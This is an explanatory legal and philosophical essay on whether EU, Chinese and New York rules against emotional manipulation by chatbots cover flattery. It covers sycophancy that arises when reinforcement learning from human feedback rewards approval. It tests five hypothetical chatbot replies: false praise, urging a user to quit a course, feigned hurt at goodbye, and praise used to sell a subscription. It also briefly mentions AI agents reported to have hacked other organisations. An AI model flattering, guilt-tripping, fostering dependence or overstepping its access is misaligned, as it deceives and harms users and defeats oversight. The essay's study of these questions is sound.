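# Can legal definitions of emotional manipulation distinguish flattery from ordinary friendliness?

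## What flattery, friendliness and manipulation mean

Companies tune chatbots to be pleasant to talk to. Many chatbots also show what researchers call sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users, praise them or validate their feelings beyond what the facts or the users' interests support. A sycophantic chatbot may call a weak business plan brilliant, or side with whichever party to a quarrel is using it. The European Union, China and several US states have written rules against emotional manipulation by AI systems, each with different wording. It is hard to tell whether most of these rules cover flattery, because a flattering reply and a kind one can sound much the same.

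On 28 October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on how chatbots may behave with children under 18, and the state attorney general can sue over violations, as Levy reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The law began as the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026). From 1 January 2027, it forbids companies to give minors a chatbot whose outputs "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". It defines fourteen terms, including "person" and "minor", but not "flattery" or "sycophancy", so anyone applying the law must look elsewhere for their meaning.

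### Warmth, flattery and sycophancy

Warmth is a friendly, caring tone. A warm teacher can tell a student that an essay fails, so warmth is compatible with candour and disagreement. Flattery is praise or approval that does not depend on whether the person or the work deserves it. Sycophancy includes flattery but also other behaviour, such as a chatbot going along with a false claim about history.

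In *Flattery*, the philosophers Eylon and Heyd (2008) explain that truth is the wrong test for flattery, because a flatterer can knowingly give a true compliment. The compliment still tells the listener nothing, because the flatterer wanted something and would have given a false one just as readily if that had worked better. Eylon and Heyd compare flattery to counterfeit money and say that it relates to compliments as lying relates to assertions. It also depends on context. Listing someone's degrees and awards is proper when introducing a public lecture but becomes flattery at a private dinner. A false compliment isn't always flattery either, since a person who wants nothing in return may just be tactful.

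Eylon and Heyd distinguish flattery by its motive, the wish to win favour. This test is hard to apply to chatbots. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) observe that human sycophancy is deliberate, whereas AI systems have no intentions or self-interest of the ordinary kind, and their sycophancy emerges from training data, training objectives and design choices. If flattery requires a motive, chatbots cannot flatter, and New York's ban on chatbot flattery applies to nothing. It seems better to keep the unreliability that Eylon and Heyd identify and drop the motive. If a system would have praised a worse story just as highly, its praise is worthless as praise, whatever happened inside the system. Plato provides a precedent in the *Gorgias*. As Eylon and Heyd read it, he counts pastry cooks and orators as flatterers because they aim at pleasure without regard for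 what is good, though some of them may not know that there is anything shameful in their trade.

If a definition of flattery leaves out motive, a single reply is often not enough to show whether it is flattery, because that depends on what the chatbot would have told someone whose work was worse.

Aristotle's account of flattery, which Eylon and Heyd also discuss, brings motive back in. The friendly person is pleasant in the right way. Someone who is too pleasant is obsequious if they have no further aim, and a flatterer if they seek their own advantage. A chatbot by itself looks obsequious, but the company behind it may well earn more when users stay longer or pay for a subscription. The same reply can therefore count as obsequious or as flattery in Aristotle's sense, depending on whether one looks at the software or the business.

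Du and colleagues divide sycophancy into three types, according to what the chatbot endorses. In informational sycophancy, the chatbot agrees with a factual error, such as a user's claim that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Cognitive sycophancy is uncritical agreement with an interpretation or judgement. In Du and colleagues' example, a user who has failed an exam concludes that their whole future is ruined, and the chatbot replies that they are probably right. Affective sycophancy reinforces an emotional state, as when a user is furious with a colleague and the chatbot answers that they are absolutely right to be that angry and that anyone would feel the same.

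The three types are not equally easy to recognise. A reader can settle the case of Sydney with an atlas, and most people would see on reflection that the reply about the exam is a poor inference. The reply to the angry user is harder to judge, because it is close to what a good friend might say on a bad evening, and whether it is excessive depends on what the colleague did, which the chatbot does not know. Du and colleagues distinguish empathy, which aims at understanding, from sycophancy, which aims at pleasing. This distinction again depends on the speaker's aim, so it has the same problem when the speaker is a machine. Their definition is also slightly too narrow for praise, because it covers only validating a user's assertions, and a chatbot can flatter a user who shares a poem without asserting anything.

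A chatbot can learn to behave like this without being instructed to. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then commonly adjust it by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare alternative replies, the developer fits a scoring model that predicts which reply people will prefer, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score measures approval, not whether the reply was accurate or helped the person. If people favour agreeable replies even slightly more often than the merits justify, the scoring model will learn to score agreement highly, and training will amplify it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had 500 people talk to three chatbots with identical instructions on tone, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the one that affirmed their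 views, ahead of a neutral one and one that challenged them. This gives some support to the premise that people favour agreeable replies, but it doesn't test whether training amplifies that preference. The resulting flattery can be conspicuous enough that a developer withdraws the model, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Most of the laws forbid manipulation, or something close to it, without mentioning flattery, so it matters whether flattery is manipulative. Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which removes acceptable alternatives, but they disagree about how to define it. Three especially influential accounts give different answers about sincere praise, insincere praise and open flattery, which both sides recognise as flattery. All three are general theories of manipulation,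 so applying them to flattery requires inference. A chatbot's praise can be called "sincere" only in the sense that it matches the quality of the work.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. According to a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an influence is covert if people are not conscious of it and could not easily become so. The reasoning is that people who can see an influence can take it into account. If my friends wave a martini at me and I know they are tempting me, I can weigh that, and the choice remains mine.

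Sincere praise easily passes this test, at least when nobody has timed it to serve a concealed plan. Insincere praise is harder to classify, because the user sees the compliment but not that they would have received it regardless of merit. If that is enough to make the influence hidden, insincere praise that changes a decision is manipulation. If the user must be unaware of the influence itself, much flattery is not manipulation. Open flattery is not manipulation on this account, however well it works. It may work quite well, since Du and colleagues cite studies in which people responded warmly to a computer's flattery even when they recognised it as insincere. A notice reading "this chatbot tends to flatter" would therefore remove the manipulation but might leave most of the effect.

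The usual objection to the hidden-influence account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative even though they are easy to notice. Defenders can answer that if the target sees through a guilt trip but can't resist it, it is coercion, and if the target can resist it but gives in, they have acted on a bad reason. This answer is consistent, but it excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation, including most of what a clingy chatbot might do.

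Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, asks what deceptive manipulation has in common with kinds that need no deception, such as tempting someone or sulking until a friend gives in. On his account, people have three psychological "levers", belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and the ones we attend to should be relevant to the matter at hand. Desires should match what we think we have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw our attention to what is important in it. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's levers away from these settings, and they can do so openly. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing a restaurant, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. Gretel already knew what he wanted, but his sulking makes his preference weigh more with her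 than it should.

Under Noggle's definition, insincere praise is clearly manipulation because the speaker is trying to make someone believe something the speaker thinks is false. The attempt is enough, even if the listener does nothing as a result. Open flattery, which nobody is supposed to believe, may also count if it is meant to make the listener prouder than the facts justify. Sincere praise is not manipulation even when it is mistaken, as when a friend honestly overrates your novel.

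That last result depends on whose ideals one uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two views. Noggle and some others ask what the influencer regards as a faulty belief or emotion, while other philosophers ask what is in fact faulty. The difference rarely matters between two people, but it matters a great deal for a chatbot, because it is doubtful that a language model regards anything as faulty in the required sense. So one either looks for the attempt to manipulate in the company that trained the model, or adopts the objective test, which also classifies the honest friend with poor taste as a manipulator. I do not see how the objective test can avoid this consequence, though a law could soften it by exempting honest mistakes.

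The restaurant case shows how far Noggle's account reaches beyond lies.

 An emotional appeal can be manipulative on this view although every fact in it is true and in plain sight.

The legal scholar Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, treats manipulation as a matter of degree. An influence is manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Without the word "sufficiently", Sunstein points out, the definition would include a good friend who describes an option in its most attractive light and in a cheerful voice. Sunstein also requires an effort to influence a choice, so taking someone to lunch only to put them in a good mood is not manipulation, even though it bypasses their reflection entirely.

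Sincere praise with reasons attached gives the listener something to think about, so it doesn't count as manipulation here. Insincere praise that only cheers someone up resembles the lunch. If it is used to get them to buy, stay or commit themselves, it is more manipulative the more it displaces their thinking, and the same goes for open flattery. Sunstein offers a justified sense of betrayal afterwards as a rough sign of manipulation. A writer would probably feel betrayed on learning that the chatbot had called every story it received a masterpiece, and more so if they had acted on the praise.

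The accounts therefore differ most on flattery that pleases people without steering them toward anything. On Noggle's account, such flattery is manipulative when it is insincere. It is not manipulative on Sunstein's account or on that of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, because there is no decision for it to influence. A law against manipulation based on either of these two accounts would leave out a good deal of flattery, while a ban on flattery would cover conversations that involve no manipulation under either account.

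### One story and five replies

We can compare the laws using a single example. A user shares a mediocre short story with a chatbot, with competent sentences but a predictable ending, and says they are going to quit their course to write full time. The chatbot could reply in five ways.

- Reply A is warm and candid. The chatbot thanks the user for sharing the story, picks out a passage of dialogue that works, says that the ending is easy to guess, and asks whether they could go on writing without leaving the course.
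- Reply B praises the story far beyond its merit. It is one of the finest the chatbot has seen, and any magazine would be lucky to have it. The reply does not mention the course.
- Reply C endorses quitting. Real writers trust their instincts, and the user should leave now.
- Reply D comes when the user says goodbye. The chatbot says that it is hurt that they are going so soon.
- Reply E ties praise to a purchase. A talent like this deserves the paid subscription, and the chatbot offers to sign the user up.

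Reply A is friendly and passes on every account. Reply B is pure flattery. If the user had only shared the story, B would have been a pleasant untruth. But the user has also announced a decision that makes sense only if the story is good, so B bears on that decision without mentioning it, and it is unclear whether this counts as trying to influence a choice. Reply C is cognitive sycophancy. It need not praise the story, and the danger is in its advice.

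Reply D contains no flattery either. It resembles Hansel's sulk, except that Hansel presumably was disappointed. The user can see the appeal to their sympathy, which counts against calling it hidden, but they may not see that there is perhaps no hurt behind the words, and on that ground D could be a deception instead. Reply E comes closest to flattery between people, because the company stands to gain. It also shows that the wording alone does little to settle whether a reply is flattery. If the chatbot gave reply E to the author of a superb story, the praise would be true, but Eylon and Heyd would still call it counterfeit if it were offered for the sake of the sale.

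Under these accounts, it may matter whether the user is an adult or 15, even though the replies are identical. Sunstein holds that identifying manipulation requires asking how well the person can deliberate on the question at hand. A 15-year-old has less experience to help them discount a compliment or judge the consequences of leaving a course. Eylon and Heyd add that trusting people are among the most vulnerable to flattery, and that their openness to honest praise is a good quality that always carries some of this risk.

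## The EU test: a distorted decision and significant harm

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some manipulation by AI systems outright, but the bans mention neither flattery nor sycophancy. A regulator applying them asks whether the chatbot impaired someone's ability to decide and whether significant harm followed or was likely to follow, not whether the user deserved the praise. Unless both conditions are met, the bans let companies make their chatbots as charming as they like.

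There is a good case for drawing the line there. People charm and encourage each other constantly, and even undeserved praise can help, as when a teacher praises a clumsy first essay so that a nervous student will write a second. A ban on undeserved praise would require officials to decide how good an essay or a short story is. They are better placed to judge whether someone lost their savings or their health after a chatbot tried to influence them. The penalties are also too severe for a harmless compliment. A company may not sell or use a system that breaches the ban anywhere in the EU, and it faces the highest fines in the Act.

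The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are the main official account of the bans. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The ban on manipulation

For a system on the EU market, the ban in Article 5(1)(a) has four parts, and a regulator needs all of them.

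1. The system uses a subliminal technique, or a "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" one.
2. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
3. The person therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

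Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, for example through images that flash by too fast to notice. Flattery hardly fits, since the user reads the compliment. The Commission defines manipulative techniques as those that are designed or "objectively aim" to influence behaviour in a way that undermines free choice, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. Under Recital 29, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, the ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist. The EU definition is therefore wider than the account of manipulation as hidden influence, and could include a guilt trip.

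Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or the effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. Insincere praise fits this category best, because calling a mediocre story one of the finest ever written misinforms its author. True praise might also qualify, because the Commission uses EU consumer law as a guide to what distortion means, and under that law accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision.

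A material distortion has to be substantial. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowledge of the options, their risks and benefits, and the AI system's possible effects on one's own behaviour. A user who mistakes indiscriminate praise for a considered verdict lacks some of that knowledge. The regulator has to show only that the chatbot was likely to change a user's mind or capable of doing so, not that it changed a particular user's mind. The regulator usually considers the average member of the group that the system affects. If the manipulation is personal, as it easily can be in a private conversation, the regulator can consider a specific individual instead.

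Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission's factors for judging significance are how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it can be undone. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally do not qualify. Recital 29 also includes harm that accumulates over time, which matters for chatbots because a single message rarely does much damage. A hundred small effects on one person may add up to significant harm, but the Commission requires the effect on each individual to be material, so a trivial effect on a million people does not count.

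Persuasion remains lawful, and it may appeal to emotions as well as to reason. The Commission expects it to be open about the system's aims, to give accurate information and to leave people able to weigh it up. Reply A, the warm and candid one, meets this description. Insincere praise is inaccurate and so falls short of it, but that doesn't make it illegal. The ban excludes manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm, and I think this covers most flattery.

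The Commission's examples show how much the ban depends on harm. One example it gives of significant psychological harm is a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make people dependent on it, with a risk of suicidal behaviour. The ban does not apply to another companion app that also uses human-like design and makes users more engaged, but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. The two examples about health are more surprising. Subliminal influence is about as far from rational persuasion as a technique can get, yet a therapeutic chatbot may use it to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and their health improves. A well-being chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses to get them to exercise without rest or water breaches the ban if a heart attack is a foreseeable result, even if the provider never intended any of this.

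### Whether a chatbot can learn to manipulate "purposefully"

The word "purposefully" suggests that someone must intend to manipulate, although "or the effect" suggests otherwise. The drafting history partly explains this inconsistency. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's original proposal covered subliminal techniques and systems intended to modify behaviour. The European Parliament then sought to add manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the final text also covers systems that merely have the effect of changing behaviour.

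One way to reconcile the two phrases is to read "purposefully" as describing the technique and "effect" as describing what the technique does to the user's decision. The ban could then apply to a company that deliberately programs a chatbot to make people feel guilty about leaving, even if the company doesn't want anyone to neglect their job as a result. Recital 29 fits this reading because it doesn't require the provider to have intended the significant harm. But if "purposefully" requires a person to have chosen the technique, the ban would not cover a chatbot that picked up flattery in training against its developer's wishes.

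The Commission rejects that requirement and holds that the ban also covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system may learn manipulative techniques from examples in its training data, or because such techniques can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback, which can also produce sycophancy. A footnote to this passage cites the paper *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, but the Commission does not go on to discuss flattery.

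Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt, provided that the company has taken appropriate precautions wherever significant harm is reasonably likely. It is unclear whether learned flattery is incidental. Flattery that training has rewarded is systematic, which counts against calling it incidental. But the reward does not refer to leaving a course or buying a subscription, and a technique that "objectively aims" at approval does not necessarily aim at controlling what people do next.

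I think learned flattery can easily satisfy "or the effect", but it satisfies "purposefully" only in some cases. The clearest case would be a company that finds in testing that a flattering version keeps users talking longer, and releases it for that reason. If the company tried to remove the flattery and some remained, "incidental" is the better description. In cases between these, the exception makes the answer depend on what harm the company could foresee and what it did to prevent it, rather than on its purpose.

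A regulator could also try to avoid the word "purposefully". The Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category and requires only that they have the objective or effect of deceiving people. On this reading, false praise would not have to be purposeful. But the grammar of Article 5(1)(a) also allows "purposefully" to modify "deceptive", and a company facing a large fine would argue that it does. The company could also point to the exception for chatbots that "hallucinate", meaning that they make up facts by accident. Such a chatbot may not count as deceptive if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive settings such as health and education. Flattery may also be unintended, but its errors all go in the same direction, which makes them easier to foresee.

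### Age and other vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. As before, the system must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. But the regulator does not have to identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The text also does not require that the system appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that these vulnerabilities already reduce that ability.

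The Commission considers children, meaning everyone under 18, especially likely to form attachments to AI systems. It recommends caution where the harm is uncertain, because a risk that is acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children. In one of its examples, an AI-powered toy offers digital rewards and "virtual praise" to children who complete increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. This example is the closest the Commission comes to discussing flattery. The praise is objectionable because of what it gets children to do, and it would be just as objectionable if the toy praised only children who climbed well.

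For disability, the Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. The Future of Life Institute's guide to the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends the example to young people whom a therapeutic chatbot nudges into harmful behaviour. It adds that the ban can cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude, because the article refers to a system's objective or effect, not its intended use. The guide names sycophancy as one way such chatbots can reinforce harmful behaviour.

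The Commission does not count loneliness as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely, although a system that exploits it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). This gap matters for companion chatbots because loneliness is an obvious reason for an adult to use one.

It is also unclear how much the second ban helps a child who uses a chatbot meant for everyone. The Commission says that Article 5(1)(a), which has stricter conditions, takes precedence if a system would exploit people whatever their vulnerabilities, though the regulator should still consider the effects on vulnerable users. A chatbot that flatters users of all ages equally seems to fall under Article 5(1)(a). The argument for Article 5(1)(b) is stronger if the chatbot adapts its flattery to teenagers, or if the company knows that teenagers are being harmed and does nothing. In a parallel passage on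 discrimination against poorer people, the Commission treats such knowing inaction as exploitation.

### The five replies under EU law

Article 5 regulates systems, so one reply is at most evidence of how a chatbot behaves. Suppose, then, that a chatbot regularly answers aspiring writers in one of the five ways.

Reply A is lawful whatever the user's age. It may well change the user's decision, but it does so by telling them something true about the ending and asking a sensible question.

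Reply B, the extravagant praise, is a plausible case of deception. For an adult, the later steps are harder to prove. The user announced the plan to quit before the chatbot answered, so the praise may have confirmed a decision they would have made anyway. A regulator could respond that some users are still undecided when they share a story like this, and that such praise is likely to make them quit. It would then have to show significant harm. Leaving a course can be expensive, but many people can return to one, and some are better off leaving. Lasting damage is easier to foresee for a 15-year-old, who is less able to discount the compliment. Even so, I doubt that B would breach either ban unless there was evidence that young users were giving up their education.

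Reply C urges the user to leave now, so it is much more closely linked to the decision. It resembles the well-being chatbot, which also gives bad advice openly. The regulator would still need to show a manipulative or deceptive technique, and could point to the suggestion that real writers trust their instincts, which treats hesitation as proof of having no talent. But interrupting a course is less serious than a heart attack. C probably falls short of significant harm for an adult who has savings and could return. It comes closer for a 15-year-old, for whom the consequences may last.

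Reply D, the show of hurt when the user says goodbye, is the most likely to count as a manipulative technique, and it may be deceptive as well. It targets a decision the user has just made. The harm on any one evening is a few lost minutes, so an adult's case depends on months of such farewells leading to dependence on the chatbot and damage to sleep, work or health. For a 15-year-old, D closely resembles one of the Commission's examples under Article 5(1)(b), a system that simulates emotional responses with children, fosters unhealthy attachment and "manipulates engagement time". A regulator would have a serious case if the chatbot did this habitually.

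Reply E uses praise to sell a subscription. The technique and the decision are easy to identify, but the loss is the price of the subscription, which is rarely significant harm for an adult or a teenager. The harm could be significant if the chatbot sold something ruinous, such as a very expensive publishing package. Consumer law doesn't require significant harm and is the more obvious law to apply to E.

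So reply D is the most likely of the five to breach the EU bans, even though it contains no flattery. Reply B, the purest flattery, would probably be lawful if sent to an adult and might well be lawful if sent to a child.

### Is the threshold too high?

Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the Act is unlikely to prevent harm that builds up over long conversations. A chatbot that mirrors a user's mood, which is a form of affective sycophancy, may reinforce a negative mood over weeks, months or years, although each exchange looks insignificant. Krook's main example is a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot called Eliza. Krook calls showing that the chatbot purposefully manipulated him "an exceptionally high bar". The man was already in psychological distress, so it would be hard to attribute his death to the chatbot alone.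 The company also wanted an engaging product and gained nothing from his death.

Krook compares this with the British inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old. Recommendation algorithms had shown her more than 20,000 images and videos related to depression and self-harm. The coroner found that online content had contributed to her death, though no single image would have been enough. The comparison supports the claim that small exposures can add up to serious harm. It is less useful for judging liability under the AI Act, because a coroner does not have to find a purposeful technique or a distorted decision.

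The Commission's guidelines answer part of this criticism. A regulator has to show a plausible causal link and a reasonable likelihood of harm, not that a chatbot was the sole cause of a death. Krook also accepts that such harms are arguably foreseeable now that several cases are public. But the Commission excludes harm from outside factors that a provider could not reasonably foresee or control, and its example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in their life. Companies will offer this explanation in many of the saddest cases.

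Even with better evidence, Krook's example might not fit the text of Article 5(1)(a), which requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken. Someone whose mood worsens over months of sympathetic agreement may never take any particular decision because of it. The Commission tries to widen the ban by referring to behaviour and the formation of opinions and beliefs, but it is uncertain whether a court would stretch "decision" to cover a gradual decline.

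A report by SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, calls the Act's safeguards "feeble". It lists sycophancy among reported manipulative techniques, along with inducing guilt and the fear of missing out. It objects that the harm threshold indirectly allows manipulation up to a certain point, and that lonely people fall outside Article 5(1)(b). But it also argues that companion chatbots already violate Article 5(1)(a) because of their design. If that is right, the Act's wording is stronger than "feeble" suggests, and enforcement is the more urgent problem.

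I doubt that the report establishes such a general violation. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC tested Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI over about six weeks, with one simulated vulnerable user for each. They concluded that Replika had strong guardrails but fostered dependency. A test like this can document features and replies, but it cannot show how often real users become dependent or suffer the significant harm that the ban requires.

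Defenders of the harm threshold can reply that critics mistake its main virtue for a defect. Without it, authorities would have to examine every sad song in a recommendation list and every encouraging message in a fitness app. The Future of Privacy Forum finds that the conditions already contain "highly subjective elements", and decisions would depend more on these if there were no harm requirement. This reply is convincing for open emotional appeals but weaker for insincere praise, which has little value as persuasion and which nobody needs the law to protect. For flattery, the better defence of the threshold is that a ban with such heavy fines is the wrong instrument for small deceptions, but this works only if another law deals with them. The threshold also does not justify leaving lonely people out of Article 5(1)(b), since a regulator would still have to prove significant harm to them.

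### Enforcement up to December 2026

Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement began with national market surveillance authorities, which can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, changed this in summer 2026. Since 2 August, the Commission's AI Office has had exclusive competence over certain systems, according to Digital Policy Alert. These include systems from the same corporate group as their underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The AI Office would therefore generally deal with ChatGPT, because OpenAI makes both the model and the chatbot. A small companion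 company that uses another firm's model would normally remain under a national authority. This division also affects the status of the guidelines, which do not bind national authorities. The Commission must follow them when it applies the law itself, unless it can justify a departure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The Commission can also address the problem through the rules for general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Commission named harmful manipulation as one of these risks when it expanded the AI Office (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). This duty applies even if no identifiable user has made a distorted decision. It could therefore be a more practical way to make developers measure sycophancy, although it does not forbid flattering replies.

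The Omnibus added two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that create sexual or intimate images of people without their consent and one on those that create child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The first ban, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), requires neither a distorted decision nor proof of significant harm. The EU is evidently willing to drop both conditions when it can describe the forbidden output precisely and the lack of consent makes it wrongful, but flattery has no comparable marker. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the new bans until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026), but these do not concern manipulation.

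*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 because their AI agents had hacked other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described those incidents as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. As of early December, no authority appears to have published a decision that applies Article 5(1)(a) or (b) to emotional manipulation by a chatbot. In May 2025, Italy's data protection authority imposed the best-known European penalty against a companion chatbot, fining the company behind Replika €5 million, but this was for breaches of data protection law. Companies can therefore still rely only on the Commission's interpretation that a chatbot can manipulate people purposefully even when nobody intended it to.

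## The Chinese test: excessive catering and dependence

Someone who talks to an agreeable chatbot every evening may drift away from their friends without the chatbot distorting any decision they make. The EU ban is hard to apply to such cases because it requires a distorted decision. China's rules on companion services, in force since 15 July 2026, focus more on how a service affects users' attachments and their relationships with other people. They also mention "excessive catering", which is closer to sycophancy than anything in the EU bans.

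The legal scholar Chen Zihan gives the strongest defence of this approach in Legal Daily's *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026). Regulators who check a companion's messages one by one may find nothing to object to, because each is mild and lawful and the harm builds up over many messages. They therefore have to examine the product's design and the company's aims. Chen also argues that users' consent does not settle the matter. People choose a companion freely, but the choice is autonomous only if their ability to choose is sound, and a companion that offers unlimited warmth at any hour can weaken that ability. Control through pleasing is harder to recognise than coercion because the person still feels free.

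Chen argues that real relationships deserve legal protection because people develop their personalities and learn to trust one another through them. A story in People's Daily Overseas Edition's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026) illustrates this. A boy who was very attached to a chatbot was playing at the edge of some steps. When a parent warned him to be careful, he got angry and thought the parent was meddling. His mother blamed the chatbot, which always went along with him, and felt that he could no longer tell when people meant well. Her account doesn't prove that the chatbot was the cause. But if she is right, it did him some harm, even though he made no distorted decision and suffered nothing that the EU would call significant.

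Chen's argument also covers flattery that pleases people without steering them towards anything. Accounts that define manipulation by its influence on decisions leave out this kind of flattery. If a chatbot calls every story a user writes a masterpiece, the user may come to find honest readers unkind and stop showing them stories.

One objection is that adults should be free to spend their time as they like. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, finds this view in the laws of New York and California, which let users decide what form such relationships take and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. The Chinese draft rules treat users as vulnerable and also try to protect their social ties. Chen partly accepts the objection and wants the law to rely mostly on reminders, user controls and easy exits for adults.

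Another difficulty is that some real relationships are bad. A candid chatbot that encourages someone to leave a violent partner damages a real relationship, and nobody should forbid that. Defenders of the Chinese view therefore have to explain which ways of damaging a relationship are wrong, and the most plausible answer is catering to the user.

### The 2022 rules on algorithms

China had rules against addictive algorithms well before it had rules for companions. Its provisions on algorithmic recommendation in internet services, which took effect on 1 March 2022, forbid companies to set up algorithmic models that induce users to become addicted or spend excessively. A regulator doesn't have to find a deceptive message or prove significant harm. But the Chinese verb for "induce", *yòudǎo*, often suggests luring, and a company could argue that a model which learned to flatter in training was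 never set up to lure anyone.

The provisions also bar companies from using recommendation algorithms to get minors addicted to the internet. Companies must offer a minors' mode that limits content and time, and must adapt their services to older people, according to the summary in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026).

It is less clear whether a chatbot is a recommendation service. One of the five types of algorithm the provisions cover is "generation and synthesis", which literally describes a chatbot. But the settings that Xie and colleagues list are news feeds, short videos, search rankings and online shopping, and separate Chinese rules on synthetic content took effect in January 2023. The 2026 rules largely settle the question for companion chatbots by requiring providers to register their algorithms under the 2022 provisions. For general assistants, the literal wording is still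 the best argument that the provisions apply. If that argument is right, the ban on addictive models covers them too, but it concerns flattery only as a means of getting people to stay or spend.

### One wrong or several?

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic interactive services, meaning services that imitate a person, on 10 April 2026. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (Guo, 2026) gives the Chinese wording of two bans in Article 8 that matter for flattery. Literally translated, Article 8(5) forbids "excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, damaging users' real relationships". Article 8(6) forbids using emotional manipulation or similar means to induce users to make unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests.

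If the three phrases in Article 8(5) describe separate wrongs, a company breaks the law whenever its companion flatters too much. If they describe a single wrong, the regulator also has to show dependence or addiction, as well as damaged relationships.

The punctuation of Article 8(5) suggests that it lists two kinds of conduct, catering and inducing dependence, followed by a result they share, damage to real relationships. The two kinds of conduct are joined by a special Chinese comma used for items of equal rank, while an ordinary comma comes before the damage. Article 8(6) has a similar structure, and its last phrase clearly describes what the manipulation must lead to, since a separate ban on harming users' interests would make the rest of it pointless. Damage to real relationships is therefore probably a condition for violating Article 8(5), not a separate violation.

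The punctuation doesn't show whether a violation requires both excessive catering and dependence. The law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), combines them, so that the service induces dependence by catering excessively. Latham & Watkins put an "and" before the damage to relationships, which also suggests a single violation. But the legal commentator Zhang Ying, in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”* (2026), treats catering and inducing dependence as two separately banned acts. An expert in Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) describes the rule without mentioning relationships.

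The December 2025 draft (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2025) supports the narrower reading. It did not mention catering. It banned services that damage social relationships without specifying how, which could have covered honest advice to leave a partner. The final text ties the damage to catering and dependence, which looks like an attempt to narrow the ban. It is probably best read as banning a single combined wrong, in which a company caters excessively to users, makes them dependent or addicted, and so damages their real relationships. A regulator who wanted a wider ban could still argue that either catering or inducing dependence is enough, as long as relationships suffer.

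Under the combined reading, catering is also "excessive" when it makes people dependent and damages their relationships, so flattery that nobody becomes attached to is lawful. The measures do not compare the praise with the merit of the work. A talented writer might grow dependent on praise that is fully deserved, and a regulator could call that catering excessive. Article 8(5) therefore distinguishes harmful attachment from harmless attachment, not flattery from friendliness.

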